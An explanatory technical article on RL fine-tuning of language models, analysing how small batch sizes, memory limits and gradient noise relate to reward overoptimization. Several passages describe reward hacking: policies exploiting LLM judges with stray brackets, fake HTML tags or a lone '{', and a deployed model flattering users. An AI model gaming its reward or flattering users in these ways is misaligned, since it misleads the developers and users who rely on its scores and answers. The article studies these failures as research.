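# How hardware-limited batch sizes affect reward overoptimization in RL fine-tuning of language models

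## Proxy rewards, rollouts and the meanings of batch size

Reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning is a late stage of language model training. The model writes answers to prompts, a scoring procedure grades them, and an optimizer adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use RL fine-tuning to fit models to human preferences (RL from human feedback, or RLHF) and to improve them on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming (RL with verifiable rewards, or RLVR). In both cases the score only approximates what the developers want, so a model can learn to raise its score in ways they did not intend.

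Each weight update uses a sample of answers. Developers with few graphics processors (GPUs), or GPUs with little memory, often use only a few dozen answers per update. A small sample gives a noisy estimate of the direction in which the weights should move. It is less clear whether that noise also changes how far the model moves from its starting point and how readily it learns to exploit a faulty score.

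### One update, step by step

In RL terms, the model is a *policy* $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, a probability distribution over answers $y$ to a prompt $x$, where $\theta$ are the model's weights. A *rollout* is one complete answer sampled from the policy.

For a single prompt, such as a school arithmetic problem, the trainer might sample eight rollouts. A checker gives 1 to each rollout with the right final answer and 0 to the others. If two are right, the average reward is 0.25. This average serves as the *baseline*, which is subtracted from each reward to give the *advantage*, a measure of how much better a rollout scored than expected. The advantage is +0.75 for each right answer and −0.25 for each wrong one, so the optimizer shifts the weights to make the two right answers more probable and the six wrong ones less so.

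The simplest rule for this shift is REINFORCE. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write it, in slightly different symbols, as

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[(R(x,y) - b(x))\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $J$ is the expected reward, $R$ the reward and $b$ the baseline. The last factor is the direction in weight space that most increases the log-probability of answer $y$, and the advantage in front of it sets the sign and size of its contribution to the gradient. A baseline that depends only on the prompt leaves the expected gradient unchanged, and a good one reduces the variance of the gradient estimate. Trainers cannot compute the expectation exactly, so they average over the available rollouts, which makes the estimate noisy.

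### PPO and GRPO

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), gets its baseline from a second network, the *critic*. The critic learns alongside the policy to predict the reward still to come from each point in an answer. Every token (a word or piece of a word) can therefore have its own advantage, and one rollout per prompt is enough. PPO also replaces the log-probability with a clipped ratio. For each token $t$ it maximizes

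$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

where $A_t$ is the advantage and $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the rollout. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token with positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has grown by more than 20%, so there is nothing to gain from pushing it further. On the first update after sampling, the ratio is 1 and the clip does nothing. It matters only when the trainer takes several updates on the same rollouts.

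Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from Shao, Wang and colleagues in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops the critic, which saves memory, and goes back to comparing rollouts for the same prompt. For rollout $i$ in a group with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

All tokens in a rollout share this one number. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped ratio. The arithmetic problem shows what the division does: the standard deviation of two ones and six zeros is 0.46, so the right answers get an advantage of +1.62 and the wrong ones −0.54. (This uses the convention that divides by $G-1$ inside the standard deviation. *OR Else* (2026) lists that convention, group size and reward diversity among the things on which the estimate depends.)

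Suppose the trainer now uses four prompts with eight rollouts each. On the first prompt, two rollouts earn the reward, as above. On the second, only one does, and its advantage is +2.47. All eight succeed on the third, and none succeed on the fourth. In those last two groups every reward equals the group mean, so the advantages are all zero and 16 of the 32 rollouts contribute nothing to the policy gradient. The one successful answer to the second prompt carries the largest weight in the batch, and it would carry the same weight if it were wrong and the grader had rewarded it by mistake.

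Some trainers leave out the division, and this variant is called Dr. GRPO. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the division reweights groups according to how much their rewards vary. Without it, the lone success in the example would get +0.875 and each of the pair would get +0.75, a much smaller difference than with the division.

### Distance from the starting model

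The usual measure of how far a policy has moved is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a prompt $x$ and a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

*KL drift* here means the KL divergence between the current policy and the policy at the start of RL. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the current policy favours answers that were unlikely under the starting policy. If a model used to answer a yes-or-no question with "yes" half the time and now does so 90% of the time, the divergence is about 0.37 (in natural-log units).

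A *KL penalty* subtracts this divergence, times a coefficient $\beta$, from the objective. It is meant to keep the policy close to the one whose answers the reward's designers had in mind, where the reward should be most reliable. The PPO clip instead limits each round of updates relative to the policy that produced the latest rollouts. Because that policy changes every round, many small permitted steps can still add up to a large drift.

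KL penalties vary a good deal in practice. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model, the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI used a KL coefficient of 0.001 and replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty did not hold the model to its starting point. TRL, a widely used open-source training library, applies no KL penalty by default. With that setting, according to the documentation page for Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the library doesn't load the reference model or log the KL divergence.

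### When the score and the goal come apart

The reward in the formulas above is a *proxy reward*, the score that training maximizes. It can come from a reward model (a network that learns to predict human preferences), a rule, or another language model acting as judge. Experimenters need a *gold reward* to find out whether a policy is really improving. This is a score that represents the true goal and is not used in training.

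Ackermann and colleagues trained small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model as judge. The judge received the problem, the true answer and the policy's response, and returned a correctness score from 1 to 5. With no penalty to restrain the policy, the judge's scores rose sharply while accuracy under a rule-based check peaked early. The policy had started writing excessive brackets and made-up HTML tags, which the judge rewarded. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy began at 37.5% accuracy and ended at 1.9%, while the same starting model reached 72.9% when a rule supplied the reward. These figures have no error bars, but a 0.5-billion-parameter policy showed a smaller gap in the same direction over three random seeds, with 20.7% accuracy using the judge and 52.1% using the rule.

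The brackets are an instance of *reward hacking*, which means gaining proxy reward through behaviour that does not serve the true goal. *Overoptimization* is training past the point where further gains in proxy reward come with lower gold reward. A policy may well pick up a hack while its gold reward is still rising, because reward hacking refers to the policy's behaviour, not to how the two scores change over a run. Both differ from overfitting because the fault is in what the proxy measures. In *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF, Lambert points out that an overoptimized model does get better at the proxy, even on unseen prompts.

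Judges can also fail on inputs much simpler than HTML. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested a judge that accepted a lone "{" as a correct answer on 63% of 471 mathematics problems, and the words "Thought process:" alone on 61%. The problem is not limited to small models. Lambert gives the example of a deployed product, GPT-4o, which OpenAI updated in April 2025. A reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings helped produce a model that validated nearly anything its users said, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. DeepSeek-AI did not use neural reward models for its reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them in large-scale RL.

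### What "batch size" can mean

In the example with four prompts, the *prompt batch* $P$ is 4 and the *group size* $G$ is 8. The *batch size* $B = P \times G$, the total number of rollouts used in one optimizer update, is 32. With PPO, $G$ is often 1, so $B$ equals $P$.

Suppose the GPU can process only 4 rollouts at a time. The trainer can run eight forward and backward passes on 4 rollouts each and add up the gradients before changing the weights. This is *gradient accumulation*, and each group of 4 rollouts is a *micro-batch*. $B$ is still 32, and the update is the same as on a larger GPU, apart from rounding, provided the trainer normalizes the loss over all 32 rollouts. *Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) uses 2 or 4 rollouts per device and 32 or 64 accumulation steps to keep $B$ constant at 512, from 64 prompts with 8 rollouts each.

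A trainer can instead split the rollouts into *minibatches* and change the weights after each one. Splitting the same 32 rollouts into four minibatches of 8 gives four updates from one round of sampling, each with $B = 8$. From the second update on, the policy being trained differs slightly from the one that generated the rollouts, so the clipped ratio starts to matter. DeepSeek-AI sampled 8,192 rollouts at a time and split them into 16 minibatches, which gives 16 updates with $B = 512$ (32 questions, 16 rollouts each). PPO trainers may also go through the same rollouts several times, reshuffling before each pass. *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (2026) formalizes this procedure with a batch size that counts individual steps rather than rollouts. For a language model, each step is a token.

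Published batch sizes are therefore easy to misread. *Right Makes Might* (2026) uses "mini-batch" for the whole set of responses from one round of sampling, while DeepSeek-AI uses it for a sixteenth of such a set. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports a rollout batch size of 8 and a global batch size of 64 for the same update, because the first number counts prompts and the second counts rollouts. *GrepSeek* (2026) gives its global batch as 256 questions, so $B$ is $G$ times that number. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a *generation batch*, the rollouts in progress at one time, which in its experiments was twice the number used for an update.

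Small values of $B$ occur in practice. The single-GPU runs in *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) used 4 prompts with 4 rollouts each, a batch of 16. TRL's defaults are 8 rollouts per device, a group size of 8 and no gradient accumulation, which on one GPU gives an even smaller batch of 8 rollouts, all from a single prompt.

### The question and three candidate answers

If the starting model, prompts and proxy reward stay fixed, the effect of shrinking $B$ on reward hacking may depend on when the runs are compared. Li and colleagues reject comparing runs after equal numbers of updates, because the larger-batch run has by then used more rollouts. They compare runs after equal numbers of rollouts instead. For overoptimization, one could also compare runs at equal proxy reward or equal KL drift, and these comparisons may give different results.

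Small batches might make reward hacking worse. With independent samples, the variance of the gradient estimate falls as $1/B$, where $B$ is the batch size. How much this matters depends on the *gradient noise scale*, the variance of the per-rollout gradient divided by the squared length of the mean gradient. When $B$ is far below the noise scale, most of each update is noise, and the policy may drift out of the region where the proxy is reliable without gaining much proxy reward. A rollout that exploits the proxy by chance also has more influence on the update in a small batch. Its weight is 1/32 in a batch of 32, compared with 1/512 in a batch of 512.

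Small batches might instead reduce overoptimization. Ackermann and colleagues argue that hacks often sit at sharp peaks of the proxy reward, where a slight change to the policy loses much of the gain, and that stochastic gradient descent inherently favours flatter regions. If noisier gradients strengthen that tendency (an extra assumption), small batches would make such hacks somewhat less likely. Training also can't reinforce a hack until one appears in a response. Lyu and colleagues' unmodified policy produced a degenerate answer of the kinds they studied in only 19 of 174,760 responses. At that rate, one would appear about every 290 updates with a batch of 32 responses, and about every 18 updates with a batch of 512.

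The rate per rollout is identical, though, which suggests the remaining possibility that batch size hardly matters once the other settings are retuned. In *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization*, Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman (2021) call an algorithm *batch-size invariant* if, when the batch size changes, other settings can be adjusted to preserve its behaviour as a function of the number of examples processed. They expected this to hold only for sufficiently small batches. The upper limit is usually called the *critical batch size*, beyond which larger batches bring sharply diminishing returns per sample. Li and colleagues adapt the idea to language models by scaling the learning rate with the square root of $B$ and checking whether the curves of evaluation performance against rollouts consumed stay within a fixed tolerance of each other. Their definition allows the resulting policies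 to differ as long as they perform alike. A claim of invariance for reward hacking has to be stronger, because gold reward and KL drift would also have to match.

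## What limited memory forces and what it leaves open

A GPU's memory puts a hard limit on how many rollouts it can process at once, but a trainer can still use a larger batch size $B$ by processing the batch in pieces. Separating the memory a run needs before its first rollout from the memory each rollout adds helps show which parts of the run the limit affects.

### Memory needed before the first rollout

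Suppose a trainer updates all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model with Adam, the usual optimizer. For every parameter, Adam keeps running averages, called *moments*, of the gradient and its square. Most trainers also keep a 32-bit *master copy* of the weights in addition to the 16-bit copy used for computation.

| Item | Bytes per parameter | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 14 GB |
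| 16-bit gradients | 2 | 14 GB |
| Adam's moments, 32-bit | 8 | 56 GB |
| 32-bit master copy | 4 | 28 GB |
| Total | 16 | 112 GB |

An H100, a common data-centre GPU, has 80 GB of memory. *PocketRL* (Chung and Du, 2026) gives a total of 113 GiB for Qwen2.5-Math-7B (a GiB is about 1.07 GB). This is close to 112 partly by coincidence, because the model has 7.6 billion parameters and the total omits gradients but includes a second 16-bit copy of the weights for the inference engine that generates the rollouts. Adding gradients would bring the total to about 128 GiB.

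The master copy is hard to cut because RL updates are tiny. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, Adam moves a weight by roughly $10^{-6}$ per update. Near a weight of 0.02, neighbouring values in the usual 16-bit format are about 0.0001 apart, so without a master copy, rounding would leave the weight unchanged after most updates. Chung and Du replace the master copy with a four-bit record of each weight's rounding error. When they removed that record too, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, was 60.9% after 500 updates instead of 69.05%.

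PPO keeps four models in memory. If each has 7 billion parameters, the policy and the critic, trained the same way, take 112 GB each. The frozen reward model and the frozen reference model for the KL penalty take 14 GB each, for a total of 252 GB. GRPO has no critic, so it needs 140 GB. With a rule as the reward and no KL penalty, it needs only the 112 GB for the policy.

### Memory that each rollout adds

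During generation, the model stores a key and a value vector in every layer for each token so far, which saves recomputing them for the next token. For this *KV cache*, Li and colleagues give the formula

$$m_{\mathrm{KV}} = 2\, L\, H\, d\, S\, s$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $H$ the number of key-value heads, $d$ the size of each head, $S$ the number of tokens and $s$ the bytes per number. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers and 4 key-value heads of size 128. At 16 bits per number its cache takes 57 kB per token, or 88 MB for a rollout of 1,536 tokens including the prompt.

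Training on the same rollout takes far more memory, because the backward pass uses the intermediate results of the forward pass, called *activations*. Trainers usually keep only some layers' outputs and recompute the rest. *RPEG* (2026) includes this technique, activation checkpointing, in its memory model. Keeping one output per layer takes about 0.3 GB for this rollout. The *logits*, a score for each of the 152,064 entries in the model's vocabulary at every position, take 0.93 GB at 32 bits, and their gradient takes the same amount. The total is about 2.2 GB, roughly 25 times the KV cache. This is an estimate, and trainers that compute the logits in chunks need less. *Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training* (2026) also finds that logits, entropy calculations and activations dominate the part of GRPO's memory that grows with context.

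Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, saw the same asymmetry with adapters so small that optimizer memory was negligible. Their gradient-free method, which only generates answers, holds 10 to 71 sequences in memory on a 24 GB card, depending on the 7- or 8-billion-parameter architecture. GRPO could not fit a micro-batch of 4 on three of those architectures.

### What adapters, quantization and offloading save

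Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small added matrix product in each layer, so only the adapter needs gradients and optimizer moments. For a 4-billion-parameter model, *Cooperative Coevolution* puts the fixed memory of full GRPO at 69.44 GiB and that of GRPO with LoRA at 18.55 GiB, of which the adapter's 80 million parameters account for 1.19 GiB. An adapter of the same size on the 7-billion-parameter model would reduce its 112 GB to about 15 GB. With LoRA, the reference model also needs almost no extra memory, because switching off the adapter recovers the starting policy.

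Quantization stores the frozen weights in fewer bits. In test runs for *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter architecture with LoRA needed 67,011 MiB at 8,192 tokens with 16-bit weights and 35,947 MiB with 4-bit weights. Doubling the tokens to 16,384 added about 10,900 MiB to the 16-bit version, a cost that quantizing the weights does little to reduce. (These were one-step probes with random weights, not RL runs.)

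When this isn't enough, trainers can move data to the host computer's memory and back. *RL in the Wild* (2025) describes deployed RL jobs that offload the optimizer state this way to avoid running out of GPU memory, although the transfers take extra time.

Some of these memory-saving methods may also change how the model learns. Chung and Du compress each gradient into a small number of directions, which, together with their other changes, reduces the 113 GiB to 18 GiB. With three seeds per method, their compressed 7-billion-parameter runs averaged 43.0% across six mathematics tests, compared with 40.1% for ordinary training. They suggest that compression reduces fitting to noise in the sampled rewards, but they did not test this, and the compressed runs also used a different variant of Adam. Whatever the cause, a small-GPU run and a large-cluster run may differ in more than $B$.

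### Why memory limits only the micro-batch

Suppose a GPU can generate 32 rollouts at a time and train on 4, and the target is $B = 512$. The GPU can generate 16 waves of 32 and store the results as text, which takes almost no space. After all 512 are scored and their advantages computed, it accumulates gradients over 128 micro-batches of 4 before the update. Peak memory is about what a batch of 4 would need. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) notes that generating fewer rollouts at once reduces the KV cache's peak memory proportionally, but also reduces concurrency.

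Splitting the batch does not reduce fixed memory, such as optimizer state. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026), which is about training probes rather than RL, gives an example from a 70-billion-parameter model. Its largest probes needed 388 GB of optimizer state before the first step, so those runs failed at initialization whatever the micro-batch size. The output calculations would have needed 235 GB for the full batch, but micro-batching could reduce that. For RL fine-tuning, the available memory must hold the fixed part plus at least one rollout.

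RL trainers use accumulation on this scale. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 8 GPUs with a per-device batch size of 4 and 64 accumulation steps. If the batch size counts rollouts, as is usual, each update used 2,048 rollouts.

The number of rollouts a developer can afford usually limits $B$. The GSM8K runs in *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* made 3,000 updates with 16 rollouts each, on a GPU with 141 GB of memory. At $B = 512$, the same 48,000 rollouts would have been enough for only about 94 updates. The paper's runs on harder problems also used 16 rollouts per update, even though their length limit was 2,048 tokens instead of 256, which suggests that memory did not determine the batch size in the GSM8K runs.

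### Errors that break the equivalence

Accumulation reproduces the large-batch gradient only if every rollout gets the weight it would have had in one pass. For a loss that averages over tokens, the gradient is

$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{m}\sum_{i \in m}\sum_{t} A_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x_i, y_{i,<t})$$

where $m$ runs over the micro-batches, $i$ over the rollouts in each, $t$ over the tokens, and $N$ is the number of answer tokens in the whole batch. A common mistake is to divide each micro-batch by its own token count and then average the results. If a 100-token answer and a 1,000-token answer sit in separate micro-batches, each token of the short answer then counts ten times as much as each token of the long one, when all should count equally.

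TRL offers both versions. According to Hugging Face, TRL's default loss, "dapo", divides by the token count of the whole accumulated batch, while "bnpo" uses the local count, so bnpo results can vary with the micro-batch even when $B$ stays constant. With one rollout per device, bnpo becomes the original GRPO loss, which tends to favour short answers when the advantage is positive and long ones when it is negative. A bnpo user who shrank the micro-batch to fit a smaller GPU would unintentionally change the objective.

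The trainer has to compute advantages over whole groups. In the arithmetic example with two right answers out of eight, the right answers get +1.62 and the wrong ones −0.54. If a faulty trainer computed advantages separately for two micro-batches of 4, and both right answers landed in the first, their advantage would fall to +0.87, the two wrong answers in that micro-batch would get −0.87, and the other four wrong answers would get zero. TRL guards against incomplete groups by requiring the total batch to be a multiple of $G$.

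Gradient clipping, which caps the length of the gradient before an update, must also come after the micro-batch gradients are summed. Otherwise a micro-batch with an unusually large gradient gets less weight than it should.

The last error is to update the weights too early, which turns micro-batches into minibatches. ms-swift, another open training library, has separate settings for the number of micro-batches per round of generation and the number per update. Swift's *GRPO* documentation gives the example of 16 and 8, which produces two updates per round. If a user halves only the second setting, each round produces four smaller updates, and all but the first use rollouts from a slightly older policy.

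### Prompts or rollouts: what the libraries count

TRL sets batch size in rollouts, which its documentation calls completions. Its defaults give one prompt and 8 rollouts per update on one GPU, but 8 prompts and 64 rollouts on 8 GPUs. The same script therefore trains with a different $B$ on different hardware unless the user adjusts the accumulation steps. On one GPU, 64 accumulation steps would bring $B$ to 512.

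ms-swift also counts rollouts. In its documentation's worked example, 8 GPUs with 4 rollouts each and 8 accumulation steps give $B = 256$. Each round of generation produces 512 rollouts from 8 prompts, enough for two updates. If the groups of 64 stay together, each update draws on only 4 prompts, which is easy to miss behind a batch size of 256.

In verl, a widely used library, the main batch-size setting is the number of prompts. nano-verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* page, which documents the same settings, says to multiply this number by the group size to get the number of rollouts. A value of 64 with 8 rollouts per prompt therefore means 512 rollouts in verl but would mean 64 in TRL. The group size defaults to 1, so GRPO users have to raise it to get multiple rollouts per prompt to compare. The page describes the micro-batch settings purely as a way to avoid running out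 of memory and says they should not affect convergence.

### Why small batches waste hardware

Gradient accumulation can recover the gradient of a large batch, but generating rollouts in small waves is slow. The GPU must read all the model's weights from memory each time it adds one token to every active rollout, and with few rollouts this takes longer than the arithmetic. For the 7-billion-parameter model on an H100, which reads about 3.35 TB per second, reading 14 GB of weights takes at least 4.2 milliseconds, so a single rollout can grow by at most about 240 tokens per second. With 32 rollouts, the GPU still reads the weights only once per step, and KV caches of 1,000 tokens each add only 1.8 GB in total. Each step therefore takes about 13% longer but produces 32 tokens instead of one.

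Unlike decoding, training can often keep a GPU busy with only a few rollouts, because the GPU can process all the tokens of a finished rollout in parallel. Li and colleagues calculate that for a 110-billion-parameter model, going from 1 to 32 active rollouts makes a decoding step 2.32 times as long, so throughput rises 13.8-fold. The same increase makes a training step 32 times as long, so training throughput doesn't change.

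Their measurements on fixed hardware follow this pattern. With PPO, raising the batch fourfold, from 256 to 1,024 rollouts, increased collection time 1.74-fold, from 39 to 68 seconds, so throughput rose 2.29-fold. If collection time consists of a fixed part plus a constant amount per rollout, these two points imply a fixed part of about 29 seconds. Extrapolating below the batch sizes they measured, we would expect a batch of 64 to take about 32 seconds, which is over seven times as long per rollout as a batch of 1,024.

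Larger batches sped up collection less with GRPO, where quadrupling the batch raised throughput by a factor of 1.36. Doubling the batch from 128 to 256 prompts, with 8 rollouts each, roughly doubled the policy update time, from 101.3 to 208.6 seconds. Over the whole training loop, throughput at 64 prompts per update was 73% of that at 128, while learning per rollout changed little across that range once the learning rate was retuned.

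The memory available for the KV cache limits how many rollouts can be active at once. *RL in the Wild* reports a programming task with long answers in which the inference engine often had to evict caches and recompute them. On a small GPU, a larger $B$ helps throughput only up to the number of rollouts that fit in the cache. Any additional rollouts wait for earlier ones to finish.

### Choices under a fixed budget

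A developer without enough memory for the batch they want can use fewer prompts per batch. This keeps the groups intact and the advantages comparable, but each update is based on fewer prompts.

Cutting rollouts per prompt preserves the variety of problems but weakens the comparison within each group. In Kulkarni and colleagues' logs for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 35% of groups of 4 had identical rewards and so gave no policy gradient, compared with 13% if the answers had been independent. Because answers to the same prompt were correlated, 4 of them gave only as much information about the model's pass rate as 2.2 independent answers. This favours more prompts with fewer rollouts each for measuring accuracy, but it doesn't carry over directly to the gradient, since GRPO subtracts the group mean and with it much of the difference in difficulty between prompts. Groups with identical rewards can also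 do harm if the KL penalty stays on, because the penalty is then their only contribution to the policy update. In *An Improved Post-Training Framework for Small Language Models*, a UCLA thesis on 1.5-billion-parameter models trained with LoRA on one A100, switching the penalty off for those groups brought substantial gains.

Shorter answers save memory and time in both phases. TRL's default limit is 256 tokens, while Chung and Du allowed 3,000. But a tight limit changes the task, because it can cut off a correct solution before its final answer and it rules out the padded answers that a length-biased reward model would score highly.

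Reusing rollouts for several updates reduces the generation needed per update, and the later updates rely on the clipped ratio to handle data from an older policy.

The remaining option is to keep $B$, $G$ and the length limit and accept slower updates, which leaves the gradient estimate unchanged. Chung and Du timed 100 updates of the same 7-billion-parameter workload, with 16 prompts and 8 rollouts each, in several libraries. TRL took 4.6 hours on one H100. On two RTX 5090s, consumer cards with 32 GB each, it had to offload to host memory and took 12.1 hours, and the cost rose from $12.94 to $15.67.

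## Theory of gradient noise with few prompts and few rollouts

How much a developer loses by updating on only a few dozen rollouts at a time depends on the size of the gradient noise relative to the gradient.

### Deriving the noise scale

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, derived the standard theory for training in general, including RL. It starts from a loss $L(\theta)$, which in RL fine-tuning is the negative of the expected proxy reward. Let $g$ be the true gradient of this loss, $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the gradient from one sample, and $\hat g$ the average over $B$ independent samples. Then

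$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g] = g, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(\hat g) = \frac{\Sigma}{B}$$

Now suppose the trainer takes a step of size $\epsilon$ against the estimated gradient. To second order, the loss becomes

$$L(\theta - \epsilon \hat g) \approx L(\theta) - \epsilon\, g^\top \hat g + \tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon^2\, \hat g^\top H \hat g$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves. Averaging over all the batches the trainer might have drawn gives

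$$\mathbb{E}[L(\theta - \epsilon \hat g)] \approx L(\theta) - \epsilon |g|^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon^2 \left( g^\top H g + \frac{\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma)}{B} \right)$$

The noise leaves the first-order gain, $\epsilon|g|^2$, unchanged. It only adds to the curvature term, which grows with the square of the step, so a noisier gradient calls for a smaller step. Setting the derivative with respect to $\epsilon$ to zero gives the best step and the improvement it brings:

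$$\epsilon_{\mathrm{opt}} = \frac{\epsilon_{\max}}{1 + B_{\mathrm{noise}}/B}, \qquad \Delta L_{\mathrm{opt}} = \frac{\Delta L_{\max}}{1 + B_{\mathrm{noise}}/B}, \qquad B_{\mathrm{noise}} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma)}{g^\top H g}$$

Here $\epsilon_{\max}$ and $\Delta L_{\max}$ are the values for a gradient without noise. Computing $H$ for a large model takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually assume that the loss curves equally in every direction. $H$ then cancels and leaves the simple noise scale, $B_{\mathrm{simple}} = \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/|g|^2$.

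Suppose the noise scale is 1,000 rollouts. An update on 32 rollouts then makes about 3% of the progress that an exact gradient would allow, and an update on 512 makes about 34%. The larger batch gets 11 times the progress from 16 times the rollouts, so the smaller one actually learns about 46% more per rollout. Over a whole run, the theory predicts a trade-off between the number of updates $S$ and the number of samples $E$ needed to reach a given performance:

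$$\left(\frac{S}{S_{\min}} - 1\right)\left(\frac{E}{E_{\min}} - 1\right) = 1$$

The critical batch size is $E_{\min}/S_{\min}$, the minimum number of samples divided by the minimum number of updates. In theory, it should be about equal to the noise scale. Training at that size takes twice both minimums. Much smaller batches need many more updates but barely more than the minimum number of samples.

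This favourable result for small batches depends on retuning the learning rate. In the example, the best learning rate for 512 rollouts is 11 times the best one for 32, and under the quadratic approximation any learning rate more than twice the best one raises the loss on average. These figures are for plain gradient descent. With Adam, McCandlish and colleagues found that the best learning rate grew more slowly, as $B$ to a power between 0.5 and 1, until it levelled off.

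The theory also covers only the proxy reward. A larger batch gives a better estimate of the direction that raises the proxy reward, whether or not that direction raises the gold reward too.

### Estimating the noise scale from two batch sizes

Noise makes the estimated gradient longer on average than the true one:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[|\hat g|^2\big] = |g|^2 + \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{B}$$

Measuring the squared length at two batch sizes, $b$ and $B$, therefore gives two equations for the two unknowns:

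$$|g|^2 \approx \frac{B|\hat g_B|^2 - b|\hat g_b|^2}{B - b}, \qquad \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma) \approx \frac{|\hat g_b|^2 - |\hat g_B|^2}{1/b - 1/B}$$

If the squared length averages 32.25 with 32 rollouts and 2.953 with 512, the first formula gives $(1{,}512 - 1{,}032)/480 = 1$ and the second gives 1,000, so the noise scale is 1,000 rollouts.

On a cluster, measuring the gradient's length at both batch sizes takes little extra compute, because each GPU has its own gradient before the cluster averages them. A single GPU can compare its micro-batch gradients with the accumulated one. For GRPO, each micro-batch should hold whole groups, since rollouts for the same prompt aren't independent samples. The noise scale is then measured in prompts at a fixed group size.

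Small batches make the noise scale hard to measure. With the same noise scale but batches of 4 and 32, the formula for $|g|^2$ becomes $(1{,}032 - 1{,}004)/28$, and a 3% error in either term in the numerator is larger than the difference between them. McCandlish and colleagues average the estimates of $|g|^2$ and the gradient variance separately over many updates before taking their ratio.

### Measured noise scales

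The 2018 experiments covered image classifiers, small generative models and game-playing agents. Critical batch sizes ranged from 20 to over 10 million, and the simple noise scale usually predicted them to within about a factor of ten. Average noise scales were 1,000 to 20,000 frames for agents playing Atari games and 24 million for agents playing the team version of Dota. Little can be inferred about language models from these figures because they count frames rather than rollouts. The noise scale also rose during training, as the gradient shrank. If the same happens in RL fine-tuning, the gradient estimate from a fixed batch size becomes noisier relative to its signal late in a run, when overoptimization tends to appear.

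More recent data weaken the link between the noise scale and the critical batch size. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) resumed pretraining of OLMo models from saved checkpoints at several batch sizes and looked for the largest one that did not hurt the loss after 2 billion tokens. This batch size was near zero at the start of training and levelled off at around 4,096 documents for both the 1- and 7-billion-parameter models. The noise scale was several orders of magnitude lower. Merrill and colleagues point out that the theory assumes plain gradient descent and equal curvature in every direction, whereas language models train with Adam and may not have equal curvature.

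Part of that gap comes from how the critical batch size is defined. *OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026) releases measurements from 433 training runs and defines the critical batch size as the point where the extra computation exceeds 20%. By this definition, the noise scale again underestimated the critical batch size for generative models, though by much less, and overestimated it for an image classifier. Aach and colleagues regard the criterion used for OLMo as closer to the largest batch that still trains stably. In one of their language model setups, changing the learning rate changed the measured noise scale by almost a factor of ten, because a rate that is too low for the batch size inflates it. A developer would therefore need a well-tuned run to get a meaningful measurement.

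None of these newer runs used RL, but Li and colleagues provide an indirect measurement from GRPO training of a 30-billion-parameter model. As the number of prompts per update, $P$, increased from 64 to 1,024, with 8 rollouts each, the length of the gradient fell roughly as $P^{-0.468}$. Pure noise would give $P^{-0.5}$, and a noiseless gradient would not shrink. Under the formula for $\mathbb{E}[|\hat g|^2]$, the measured exponent implies a noise scale of about 5,000 prompts. This estimate is rough because an exponent of −0.49 would imply about 17,000. Either way, noise dominated the smallest batch, which had 512 rollouts, and an update on 32 rollouts would be noisier.

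### Noise from prompts and noise from rollouts

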